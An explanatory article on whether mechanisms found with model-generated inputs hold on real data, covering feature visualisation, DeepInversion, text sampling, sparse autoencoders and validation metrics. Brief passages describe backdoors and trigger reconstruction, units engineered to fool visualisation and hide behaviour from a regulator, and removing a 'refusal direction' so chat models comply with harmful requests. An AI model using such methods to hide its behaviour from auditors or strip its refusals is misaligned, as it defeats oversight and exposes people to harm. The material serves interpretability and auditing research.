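# Whether mechanisms found on model-generated inputs hold on real data

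## Explaining a network without its training data

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs, with the aim of describing the steps in terms a person can follow. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts over many examples until the outputs are right. Most interpretability methods need data to run through the network, and the natural choice is its training data or more of the same kind. Analysts often have neither. The developer may keep the data secret, privacy law may stop a hospital from sharing the scans it used, or nobody may have kept a copy.

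Researchers studying large language models usually lack the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable releases with downloadable weights included the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. The Open Source Initiative, which is responsible for that definition, argues in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* that weights alone do not give outsiders the access they need to study a system. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen AI companies on how much they disclose. The average was about 40 out of 100, and training data was among the most opaque topics. Releasing weights did not guarantee openness about other topics. IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of open models, averaged 30.

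An analyst who lacks a network's training data can use the network to generate inputs and study the mechanisms that process them. These may or may not be the mechanisms the network uses on the data it was built for.

### Units, features and circuits

A unit is the smallest part of a network that analysts usually examine. It may be a single neuron or, in many image networks, a channel, which applies one small filter at every position in the image. A typical unit computes u(x) = ReLU(Wx + b), where x is the values from the previous layer, W is the weights on those values, and b is a constant offset. ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The unit's output for a given input is called its activation. Activations change with the input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends.

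In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe units in an early layer of InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. These units respond to curved lines with a radius of around 60 pixels, each unit at its own orientation. A curve at a given orientation is a feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents. Olah and colleagues identify features with directions, which are weighted combinations of the units in a layer. A single unit is the simplest such combination, but they need the broader definition because many units respond to more than one thing. For example, one neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

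A circuit is a set of connected units or features, along with the weights between them, that carries out one computation. In InceptionV1, for instance, features for wheels and windows feed into a feature for cars. A mechanism here means a feature or circuit together with its causal role in the network's output. To establish the wheel feature's role, an analyst would have to intervene, for example by setting its activation to zero and checking whether the network gets worse at recognising cars.

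The same ideas apply to text. Chat models refuse many harmful requests, and Arditi and colleagues found a direction in their activations that controls refusal. They ran the model on a set of harmful instructions and a matching set of harmless ones, recorded the activations in a middle layer at the last token of each instruction, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The difference is the "refusal direction". Removing it from the activations at every layer and token makes the model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, so the direction has a causal role and counts as a mechanism.

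Most features don't come with such a convenient pair of contrasting inputs, and analysts often want a list of candidate features before they know what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Analysts treat the dictionary entries, called latents, as candidate features and interpret each one by looking at the inputs that activate it.

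An analyst may want to find a backdoor, which is a behaviour that someone hid in the network during training and that a particular input pattern, called the trigger, activates. For example, a classifier with a backdoor might read ordinary road signs correctly but label any sign with a small yellow square on it as a speed limit.

The training distribution assigns a probability to every possible input, and the training examples were drawn from it. Real data means inputs drawn from this distribution, whether or not they were in the training set.

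### Why the choice of inputs matters

An analyst could in principle read a network's weights directly, without using inputs, but a weight only links two units, so interpreting it requires knowing what those units respond to. Olah and colleagues read the weights that connect an early curve detector to a more sophisticated one. These weights form a five-by-five grid, and the large positive values lie along a curve. The researchers could make sense of the grid because they already knew, partly from looking at images, what both units respond to. Most methods therefore feed inputs through the network and record the activations, so their findings can depend heavily on which inputs are used.

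In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed that what a neuron appears to represent can depend heavily on the dataset used to study it. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and looked at which sentences activated each neuron most. For neuron 221 in the final layer, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages opened with a date and reported an event, and those from a collection of novels described people pulling things out of pockets and briefcases. An analyst with only one of these collections would have had a clear and apparently well-supported interpretation of the neuron.

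Neuron 221 was not unusual. Two annotators both found a pattern in the top ten sentences for 80% of the neurons they checked, compared with 14% for randomly drawn sentences. But each neuron showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections, and random directions showed patterns about as often as neurons did. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by the geometry of BERT's activation space. Each collection occupies its own region of that space, so the most extreme sentences along any direction come from a different place in each collection, and sentences that are close together tend to be similar. All four collections were real English text, and Wikipedia and the novels were even sources of BERT's training data, so real data can also mislead when the sample covers only a small part of the training distribution.

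Newer methods still depend on data. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* found that SAE features in Google's Gemma 2 models that track whether a question is answerable transferred inconsistently to questions from other domains. *Circuit Insights* (2025) generated descriptions of features from the circuits they take part in. Descriptions based on 2.3 billion tokens of text did best, although those based on 24 million remained competitive. Adding information from the weights made the results less sensitive to the size and make-up of the dataset, but the weights mostly supplemented the data.

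### Inputs from the network itself

An analyst studying an image network can start from random noise and adjust the pixels until a chosen unit responds as strongly as possible. A language model can generate its own text from only the marker that opens a document. An analyst who suspects a backdoor can reconstruct a trigger by searching for an input pattern that sets off the suspected behaviour.

Researchers who try to explain a network without its training data hope that training has left traces of that data in the weights. For language models, the argument for this is fairly direct. Training pushes the model's predicted probabilities for the next token towards the frequencies in the training text, so text sampled from a well-trained model ought to resemble the training text. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) rely on this argument in *FaithfulSAE*. They note that the makers of the LLaMA models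 do not disclose the training data, and they treat the trained model as a stand-in for its training distribution.

The argument is weaker for an image classifier, which has to tell classes apart but not produce typical photographs. Still, some cases are encouraging. When Olah and colleagues optimised images to activate the curve detectors, the images showed curves, and the photographs that activated the same units most strongly contained curves at the expected orientation.

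The concern is that training constrains a network only on the inputs used in training. If those inputs are all photographs, two networks could give the same outputs on every photograph, differ on all other inputs, and still have the same training loss. These other inputs make up nearly all possible images, since almost every arrangement of pixels looks like static.

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) added "silent units" to one layer of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. These units output zero on the entire training set. They switch on only when activations rise well above the levels that natural images cause, which happens when someone optimises an image for a unit. After the change, all 512 units in the layer yielded nearly the same optimised picture, while the network's accuracy on real photographs stayed the same. An analyst with only the optimised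 pictures would conclude that all 512 units detected the same thing. The researchers engineered this result, so it shows that this can happen, but not how often ordinary training produces anything similar. The possibility alone matters for some audits, and the paper gives the example of a startup that wants to hide aspects of its model's behaviour from a regulator.

Some researchers feed short artificial word sequences to a language model and look for a theme among those that activate a neuron most. These sequences are often ungrammatical, and *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) repeats an earlier warning that the neuron may be responding to something like repetition rather than the concept the analyst reads into the words.

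### Spurious and missed mechanisms

An analyst who works from generated inputs can find spurious mechanisms, which play no part on real data, and can miss mechanisms that are active only on real data. The silent units cause both errors, because their shared picture reflects nothing that happens on photographs and hides what each of the 512 units does there.

A spurious mechanism is still a property of the weights. The silent units do fire on optimised images, and a person defending the network against an attacker who can choose any input might want to know about them. But it is a mistake to use them to explain what the network does with photographs. Borrowing somebody else's data does not avoid the problem either. Cho and colleagues use the term "fake features" for SAE latents that misrepresent the model's activations, and attribute them to training SAEs on outside text that the model does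 not handle well.

The refusal direction is a good example of a miss because the analysts knew what they should have found. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* compares two SAEs for the chat model Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on 400 million tokens, but one was trained on the Pile, a public collection of mostly web text, and the other on chatbot conversation logs. The web-text SAE mostly failed to capture the refusal direction. It took more than 32 of its latents to approximate the direction better than a single latent from the chat SAE did. The suggested reason is that harmful instructions are rare in web text, so an SAE with a limited number of latents benefits little from using one to represent them. The comparison covers only one small model with one SAE per dataset, and the inputs were real text from the wrong domain, not generated text. But a network that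 generates its own inputs could also leave out rare material.

The gap barely showed in the standard quality scores. One common test replaces the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measures how much of the model's predictive performance remains. On chat data, the web-text SAE preserved 95.1% and the chat SAE 96.2%. The share of variation in the activations that each SAE accounts for differed more (75% against 81%), but an analyst could not tell from that score that refusal was missing.

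The two errors have different consequences for an auditor, who examines a network on behalf of people who will rely on it. Reporting a spurious mechanism wastes effort and can lead to a wrong verdict, such as rejecting a sound network over a backdoor that doesn't exist. It can also end the search too early, because the auditor already has an explanation. But the report is a specific claim, which someone with even a handful of real inputs can test by checking whether the unit in question fires on them. If the auditor misses a mechanism, there is no claim to test, and a network with a backdoor can pass the audit and go into use.

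Backdoors also show that generated inputs can reveal behaviour that a sample of real data misses. The attacker's examples were part of the training set, so inputs with the trigger belong to the training distribution, but a sample of clean photographs will not contain any. An auditor could run thousands of clean photographs through the network without activating the backdoor, yet might reconstruct the trigger by optimisation without using any photographs.

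A wider range of generated inputs gives rare mechanisms more chances to appear, but it also takes the network further from the conditions it was trained under. Trying to miss fewer mechanisms can therefore turn up more that don't operate on real data. Someone screening downloaded models for backdoors may accept many false alarms if each is quick to check. A long list of candidates is less useful for explaining how a classifier recognises cars if no photograph would ever activate most of them.

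## Making the network generate its own inputs

How far a generated input strays from the training conditions, and which mechanisms it activates, depends on how the analyst generates it.

### Activation maximisation

Activation maximisation is the search for an input that makes a chosen unit respond as strongly as possible. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) compare it to neuroscientists' search for the stimuli that make a brain cell fire most. When the input is an image, researchers call the result a feature visualisation.

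If a(x) is the unit's activation on image x, the search aims for

x* = argmax over x of [a(x) − λR(x)].

R(x) is a regulariser, a penalty that grows as the image looks less natural, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The analyst starts from random noise and computes the gradient of the expression in brackets, which shows how it would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. The analyst then moves every pixel a small step in the direction that increases the expression:

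x_new = x + η∇[a(x) − λR(x)],

where η is the step size, and repeats. The network's weights stay fixed throughout. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, took 2,560 steps for most of the images they made from InceptionV1.

The chosen response can be the activation of a single neuron or a whole channel, or the score for a class. For classes, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert recommend maximising the logit, the network's raw score before it converts scores into probabilities. The easiest way to raise a class's probability is often to make the other classes less likely, so an image that maximises a probability may depend more on mechanisms that lower the other classes' scores than on those that recognise the chosen class.

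A search with no regulariser usually produces an image full of noise and fine, repetitive patterns, which activate the unit strongly but do not occur in photographs. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert trace these patterns partly to layers that shrink the image by skipping positions or pooling neighbouring ones, which creates a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. A mechanism inferred from such an image is likely to be spurious, because the search over-represents the network's responses to fine patterns.

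The search also returns a single extreme image, which can leave out most of what a unit does. For one InceptionV1 unit, the image showed eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then generated several images at once and rewarded differences between them. Some of these images had no eyes and one curved upwards, which suggested that the unit responds mostly to fur. Photographs, including one of a spoon with fur-like colour and texture, broadly confirmed this. However, rewarding differences can also add unrelated details to the images.

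### Regularisers and image priors

Each way of making the images look natural favours some mechanisms over others. An analyst can remove the fine patterns by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels or by blurring the image at every step. This also suppresses edges, so the image produced for a unit that detects sharp edges or fine texture may be misleadingly soft. The analyst can instead shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly at random before each step. The image then has to activate the unit across many small changes, which few of the fine patterns do. This also works against any unit that depends on exact alignment.

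These techniques work less well on newer and deeper networks. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin et al., 2023) examines images optimised for a vision transformer, a more recent design than InceptionV1. It uses the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its peaks fall). Even with the usual regularisers, the optimised images had much stronger high-frequency waves than photographs do.

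Their method, MACO, fixes the magnitudes at the average for natural images and searches only over the phases, which matter more for how people recognise objects. The average comes from a collection such as ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, so MACO needs some real data, though only one set of averages. The earlier method also used real data, since Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert measured how colours correlate in the training set. An analyst studying a photograph classifier can take such statistics from public photographs, but those statistics could be quite wrong for a network trained on medical scans.

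Fel and colleagues also found that natural-looking images activate their target less. MACO applies random crops and adds noise during the search. When the researchers removed both, along with a mask that had little effect, the average score for the target class rose from 5.1 to 11.7, but the images moved further from real photographs of the class. They point out that an image may have to depart from natural statistics to reveal a spurious feature that the network relies on. So a regulariser strong enough to exclude mechanisms that photographs never activate may also hide mechanisms that matter.

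Other researchers use a second network, called a generator, which has learned from photographs to turn a short list of numbers z into a realistic image G(z). They search for the z whose image activates the unit most. The results look far more natural, but the generator fills in whatever usually appears together in its training data. For example, if a unit responds to fur, a generator trained on photographs of pets may draw a whole dog on a lawn, and the analyst cannot tell from the picture that the unit ignores the legs and the grass. Fel and colleagues avoid generators because they see no way to separate the network's contribution from the generator's.

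The generator can also cause the search to miss a backdoor. A generator trained only on ordinary road signs may be unable to draw one with a yellow square on it, so the search would not find the image that activates the backdoor.

### Class inversion with stored statistics

Many image networks contain a small record of their training data in their batch-normalisation layers. During training, these layers rescale each channel using its mean and variance over the current batch of images. They also keep running averages of these two numbers, which are saved with the weights for use after training.

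Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*, used this record to generate images of a chosen class, a method they call DeepInversion. They start from a batch of noise images and minimise

classification loss + image prior + α Σ_l (‖μ_l − m_l‖ + ‖σ²_l − v_l‖).

The classification loss is low when the network assigns the images to the intended classes. The image prior penalises extreme pixel values and differences between neighbouring pixels. In the last term, μ_l and σ²_l are the channel means and variances that the generated batch produces in layer l, and m_l and v_l are the stored ones. The weight α sets how closely the batch statistics must match the stored ones.

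To test the images, Yin and colleagues used them to train a second "student" network to copy the first network's outputs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the original network classified 95.4% of real test images correctly. A student trained on images optimised with the classification loss alone reached 13.6%, little better than guessing. Adding the image prior raised the student's accuracy to 30.0%, and adding the stored statistics as well raised it to 91.4%.

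Four other ImageNet classifiers assigned 80% to 94% of the images generated from a ResNet-50 to the intended class, compared with 7% to 28% when the search did not use the stored statistics. This suggests that DeepInversion mostly activates features that several networks learned from the same photographs, rather than quirks of one network.

Means and variances still leave out much of the information in the data. A channel whose value is 10 on one image in a thousand and 0 on the rest has a mean of 0.01 and a variance of about 0.1. A channel that alternates between roughly −0.3 and +0.3 from one image to the next has almost the same mean and variance. A generated batch could therefore match the recorded means and variances without containing the rare pattern. These statistics also omit which channels are active together.

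Yin and colleagues saw some of these gaps. Backgrounds were simplified, with plain green for grass and blue for ocean, perhaps because the network retains only the information that distinguishes classes. Starting every search from the same kind of noise may also have limited the images' variety. The researchers then added a term that rewards images on which the student's and the original network's predictions differ, and the student's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 93.3%.

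A harder test still showed a gap between real and generated images. The researchers removed half the filters from a ResNet-50 and retrained the rest. The network recovered to 69.8% accuracy with 100,000 real ImageNet images, but only to 60.7% with a larger set of generated images that included the more varied ones. The generated images seem to lack something the network uses on photographs. The method also requires a network that stores running averages, which vision transformers and most language models don't do because they normalise each input separately.

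### Sampling text

A language model's inputs are tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so an analyst can't adjust them in tiny steps as with pixels, but can sample them from the model instead. In unconditional sampling, the analyst gives the model only the marker that opens a document. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a program draws one at random according to these probabilities and appends it. This repeats until the program draws an end marker or the text reaches a length limit.

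If the program uses the probabilities unchanged, each kind of document appears about as often as the model's probabilities imply, so rare kinds may not appear at all. Suppose an analyst generates 100 million tokens, roughly the scale at which Cho and colleagues worked, in about 195,000 samples of 512 tokens each. A kind of document with probability one in a million will appear 0.2 times on average, and the chance of getting at least one is about 18%. The analyst would need about three million samples, or 1.5 billion tokens, to raise that chance to 95%. Even then, a single example is far too few for a sparse autoencoder to learn a latent from.

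The amount of text affects what an SAE finds even when rare documents are not the concern. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) reports results for SAEs trained on different amounts of activation data. For one SAE type on Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents that passed a strict one-to-one matching test rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction quality levelled off much earlier, so it is a poor guide to whether an analyst has generated enough text.

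Training a model on text sampled from a model gives a rough idea of what such text lacks. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models for five rounds, each round on text generated by the previous round's model. Control models trained for just as long on real text. They then measured perplexity, which rises as predictions get worse, on unseen real text. After five rounds, perplexity was 2.13 times the control's for Pythia-160M and 1.46 times for Gemma 2 2B. Information loss builds up from round to round, so a single round of sampling should lose much less.

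### Temperature and truncation

Most software for generating text lets the user alter the probabilities before each draw. If z_v is the model's score for token v, then sampling at temperature T uses

P(v) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ_w exp(z_w / T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. T = 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged, and a lower temperature favours the tokens that were already likely. The formula amounts to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that they add up to 1.

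If one continuation has probability 1% and a single alternative has the other 99%, sampling at temperature T = 0.7 lowers the rare continuation to about 0.14%, since 0.01^(1/0.7) ≈ 0.0014 and rescaling changes little. (If a hundred continuations had 1% each, all of them would stay at 1%, because temperature changes only relative odds and theirs are equal.) The effect compounds over a document. A text that depends on three such rare continuations has a probability of one in a million at T = 1 and about one in 360 million at T = 0.7.

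Truncation removes unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9, the 1% continuation above can never appear, however many samples the analyst draws.

There is a good reason to use these settings anyway. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) explains that even sampling at T = 1 can produce degenerate text, because the model occasionally samples one of the many very unlikely tokens, whose probabilities are unreliable. However, *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) found a different problem with low temperatures by tracking the entropy of a Llama model's predictions as it generated text. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. It stayed roughly level at T = 1 but declined at lower temperatures as predictable tokens accumulated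 in the text. The later parts of a low-temperature sample therefore over-represent what the model does when it is nearly certain of the next token.

Some samples end in loops. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (Kwon and Zou, 2026) sampled from sixteen open models at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9, and found that 6.8% of the texts contained a phrase repeated at least five times in a row. The rate ranged from 1.9% for DeepSeek models to 10.3% for Qwen models, and more than 96% of the loops ran to the length limit. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026), which used prompts that named a topic, reports that 2.1% of a Gemma model's continuations and 8.1% of a Llama model's were repetitive, nearly empty or otherwise degenerate. If an analyst keeps the loops, mechanisms that handle repetition will appear often in the results. Kwon and Zou cut each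 text where the loop began.

### Choosing how the text begins

Kwon and Zou gave the models 36 short openings with no topic, such as "Actually," or a few punctuation marks, rather than a bare start marker. The resulting 256,000 texts covered a wide range of subjects, but each model family had its own bias. Programming and mathematics made up more than half of the output from GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight models. Less than 0.05% of GPT-OSS texts concerned religion, compared with 4.6% of DeepSeek's.

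These frequencies are weak evidence of what a model can do. Law made up less than 0.2% of GPT-OSS's texts, the lowest share of any family, yet Kwon and Zou note that its results on legal benchmarks are not necessarily worse. An analyst who relied on nearly unprompted text would have few chances to find the mechanisms behind those results. Openings that resembled an article led to more text about medicine and biology, while conversational openings and bare punctuation led to more about mathematics and programming.

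A chat template, the set of markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, narrows the output further. When Kwon and Zou asked fourteen models for a metaphor about time using the template, most answers compared time to a river or a weaver. Without it, the models also compared time to a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow. When the researchers put one of their topic-free openings inside the template, the models often replied with a question about what the user wanted. But an analyst who leaves out the template may miss mechanisms that operate mainly in conversation, probably including refusal.

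Texts generated from the start marker alone begin with only a small part of the vocabulary. Cho and colleagues suggest raising the temperature or choosing the first token uniformly at random from the whole vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, uniform choice would give each first token about 1.5 of the 195,000 samples above on average. Unusual openings would be far more common than in the model's own distribution. Weighting each sample by the model's probability for its first token corrects any frequency count for this. The correction does not help with rare documents that begin with ordinary words.

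Ghosh and colleagues compared training SAEs on randomly selected data with training them on data selected for diversity. Random selection better preserved the original distribution of activations and usually gave better reconstructions, while diverse selection often gave latents that scored higher on automated interpretation. An analyst should therefore stay close to the model's own distribution when estimating how often a mechanism operates, but has more reason to vary the openings when looking for candidate mechanisms.

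### Whether the model processes its own text differently

Sampled text could match real text in topic and style and still produce different activations. Asvin G. and Lindsey found this in chat models. For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the median entropy of the next-token predictions was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies, which is near certainty, and 1.74 nats on web text, which is equivalent to a choice among about six equally likely tokens. Part of the gap comes from the chat format, but when five chat models each read replies from all five, every model had the lowest entropy on its own replies.

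The internal directions changed as well. Asvin G. and Lindsey located the directions in which the Llama model represents how surprising the latest token is and how uncertain the next one is. They kept the model and the chat format the same but replaced the assistant's replies with another model's. The directions for the two kinds of text were nearly at right angles to each other. An analyst who found such a direction on the model's own replies could easily fail to find the model using it on other text.

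The base model, which had only learned to predict text, showed no such gap between its own text and other models' text. The effect was also essentially absent in chat models with about 2 billion parameters. Unconditional samples from a base model are therefore a safer substitute for real data than a large chat model's replies. But if the analyst mainly wants to know how a chat model behaves in use, its own replies are the relevant inputs. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports a small gain from using a model's own text to train a tool that reads its activations. Replacing web text with the model's own reasoning in part of the training data raised the tool's score from 0.244 to 0.274.

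### Random inputs as controls

Some apparent findings would turn up on almost any input. An analyst can detect them by repeating the analysis on meaningless inputs, such as images of random pixels or sequences of random tokens. If a unit responds as strongly to noise as to an optimised image, that image is weak evidence of what the unit detects. The study of BERT's neurons used randomly drawn sentences for the same purpose.

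Cho and colleagues turned this into a score for SAEs. They run random token sequences through the model and count a latent as a "fake feature" if it is active on more than 10% of them. The fake feature ratio is the share of latents that meet this criterion. "Fake" is too strong a name, because a latent that tracks something present in every input, such as a token's position, would meet the criterion even if the model uses it on ordinary text.

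A latent that stays inactive on random tokens may still be spurious. The silent units that Geirhos and colleagues built would probably pass a test with random pixels, because noise is unlikely to raise activations enough to switch them on. Controls that more closely resemble the generated inputs are harder to pass. An analyst can shuffle the tokens within each sampled text, which keeps the word frequencies but destroys the order, or keep the Fourier magnitudes of an optimised image and randomise the phases. If a unit responds just as strongly to the scrambled version, it is probably reacting to the mix of tokens or frequencies rather than the content the analyst sees in the original.

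## What it means for a mechanism to hold, and how to measure it

A finding that survives such controls can still fail on real data, and the right test depends on what the finding claims. Suppose an analyst has studied a photograph classifier on optimised images and reports that a certain unit detects fur and raises the score for "dog". Saying that this holds on photographs could mean any of four things:

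- The unit is active on photographs.
- It responds to fur there too.
- It raises the dog score there by a similar amount.
- The analyst's list of mechanisms includes all those that photographs activate.

Readers can easily confuse evidence for one of these claims with evidence for another. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller et al., 2026) compared 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods used to support them. Roughly half could be read as saying more than the method had established, for instance because a causal-sounding verb described a correlation.

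### Activity on real data

The simplest measure is firing frequency, the share of real inputs on which the feature's activation exceeds zero or another threshold. For text, analysts usually count each token as an input.

A small sample can't show that a feature never fires, just as a limited number of generated texts can miss a rare kind of document. If a feature doesn't fire on any of 1,000 photographs, an analyst can be about 95% confident that it fires on fewer than 0.3% of photographs, but a feature that fires on one in 10,000 would usually look inactive in a sample that size. Neighbouring tokens in a document tend to resemble each other, so 1,000 of them are weaker evidence than 1,000 separate photographs.

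The size of the activations also matters. If a unit reaches 50 on its optimised image and fires on most photographs but never above 0.1, the optimised image probably shows something that photographs don't contain.

A feature can also fire on real data without the network using it. The essay *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* describes a hypothetical language model trained on text without Wikipedia. An SAE trained on that model's activations on text that includes Wikipedia may well learn a latent for Wikipedia's citation format, because this helps it compress the activations. The latent would fire reliably, even though the feature would not have helped the model during its own training.

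### Response to the same property

To check that a feature responds to the same property, the analyst uses the description ("fur") to predict which real inputs will activate the feature, then compares the predictions with the observed activations. The result depends heavily on which score is used for the comparison.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares ways to score a description of a neuron, using pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron that detects pets is active on only the dogs and the cat. A common check takes the inputs that activate the neuron most and measures what share of them fit the description. "Pet" gets a perfect score, but so does "animal", which is too broad. The reverse check measures what share of the inputs that fit the description activate the neuron, and it gives a perfect score to "dog", which is too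 narrow. Intersection over union avoids both problems by dividing the number of inputs that fit the description and activate the neuron by the number that do at least one of these. It gives 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores by corrupting the labels, so that a correct description became too narrow or too broad, and checking whether the score fell. Only five passed, including intersection over union and the ordinary correlation between predicted and observed activations. Scoring only the strongest activations failed the test. An optimised image shows only one such activation, so the analyst also needs ordinary photographs, including many on which the description predicts no response. Researchers who study image networks also measure how similar the activations from optimised and real images are at each layer.

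A description can be accurate on one kind of real data and wrong on another, as BERT's neuron 221 showed. Bolukbasi and colleagues also tracked how often particular words appeared in sentences as a BERT neuron's activation increased. In novels, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily for 27% of the neuron-word pairs. Only about 6% of pairs showed a steady change in the same direction in both the novels and a set of Wikipedia passages.

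### The same effect on the output

Ablation tests whether a part of the network matters by removing its contribution, usually by setting its activation to zero or to its average over a dataset. If m(x) is some measure of the output on input x, and m_c(x) is the same measure with part c ablated, the part's average effect on a set of inputs D is

Δ_D(c) = average over x in D of [m(x) − m_c(x)].

The causal claim holds if ablating the mechanism has about the same effect on real inputs as on generated ones. The analyst should ablate in the same way on both. A replacement value averaged over generated text may be unusual on real text, and inserting it could disrupt the network for reasons unrelated to the mechanism.

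Activation patching, which replaces an activation with one saved from another input, is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Putting a component's Louvre activation into the Colosseum run tests whether its original activation was necessary for the answer "Rome". Putting its Colosseum activation into the Louvre run tests whether that activation is sufficient. Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, the test does not pick out components that only recognise an English sentence about a place.

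These two tests can disagree. If either of two components can produce the answer alone, each is sufficient, but neither appears necessary because the other takes over. In a related result, *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves for a simplified model that, without further assumptions, how well patching a component restores a behaviour does not bound how much ablating the component damages that behaviour.

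Language models do contain such backups. Heimersheim and Nanda describe attention heads that become active when a researcher disables the head that normally does their job, and cite a study in which backups made up for about 70% of the loss. Backups complicate comparisons between real and generated inputs. If a backup works on real text but not on generated text, disabling the main head could have more than three times the effect on generated text, even though the main head does the same thing on both.

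The output measure can also create false differences. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Large chat models are much more certain of the next token on their own replies than on web text, so measuring probabilities could make the same mechanism seem to have very different effects on the two. The difference between the logits of the correct answer and a wrong one is less sensitive to the model's certainty.

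Patching results apply only to the kind of prompts used in the test. An analyst who finds an effect on generated inputs can predict the same effect on real inputs, but still has to check by repeating the intervention on them.

### Completeness and reconstruction

An analyst can test whether a circuit is complete by replacing the activations outside it with those from altered prompts and checking whether the model still shows the behaviour. The corresponding measure in backdoor research is the share of implanted triggers that a search finds. Researchers report this alongside how often a reconstructed trigger sets off the behaviour.

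For an SAE, the quickest check is how well its latents reconstruct the activations. If x is an activation vector and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction, then

explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²,

where E is the average over inputs. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that always outputs the average activation scores 0.

Explained variance treats all errors of the same size alike, even if some hardly affect the model's output. A second measure is the rise in cross-entropy when the reconstructions replace the activations:

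ΔCE = CE(with x̂) − CE(with x).

Cross-entropy is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. If replacing the model's activations with an SAE's reconstructions raises it from 2.0 to 2.2 nats, the probability of the right token has typically fallen by about 18%, since e^(−0.2) ≈ 0.82. Researchers often rescale the increase so that 100% means no increase and 0% means the increase from setting the activations to zero. If zeroing them raised the cross-entropy to 10, the SAE would score 97.5%, which makes the same 18% drop look much smaller.

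An SAE trained on generated text should do nearly as well on real text by both measures. A large drop suggests that the SAE has missed something. But a good score doesn't show that the individual latents are right, because many different sets of directions can reconstruct the same activations.

Requiring an SAE to use few latents at once narrows the choice of directions but can also favour the wrong ones. Suppose a model has one feature for legal vocabulary and another for numbered lists, and the two nearly always occur together in its generated text. An SAE could represent both with a single latent whose direction lies between theirs. This would use fewer latents and reconstruct the model's activations on that text almost as well, but the latent would match neither feature.

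Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the problem on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They built 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 random feature directions, with about 20 active at a time, and made some features much more frequent than others. They trained four types of SAE on these vectors, each with 3,200 latents. All four explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them among the most frequent. The fourth, TopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest latents for each input, recovered 43%.

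Features in a real network may be easier to recover than random directions. But Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on the activations of real language models while keeping some of the SAEs' weights at or near their random starting values. These SAEs explained 79% of the variance and scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 85% and 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. Even a readable description is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right direction.

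### Matching two sets of features

A more direct test of completeness trains one SAE on generated text and another on real text, then looks for the same features in both. Each latent has a decoder vector, which is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. If d_j is a decoder vector from one SAE and d′_k is one from the other, their cosine similarity is

S_jk = (d_j · d′_k) / (‖d_j‖ ‖d′_k‖).

The cosine similarity of two latents is 1 if their vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The Hungarian algorithm then pairs the latents to maximize total similarity, with no latent in more than one pair. A pair counts as a match if its similarity is above a threshold, usually 0.7.

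The one-to-one rule prevents several near-copies of a latent from being matched to the same partner. It may matter little in practice, since Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, got almost the same set of matched features when they paired each latent with its nearest neighbour instead.

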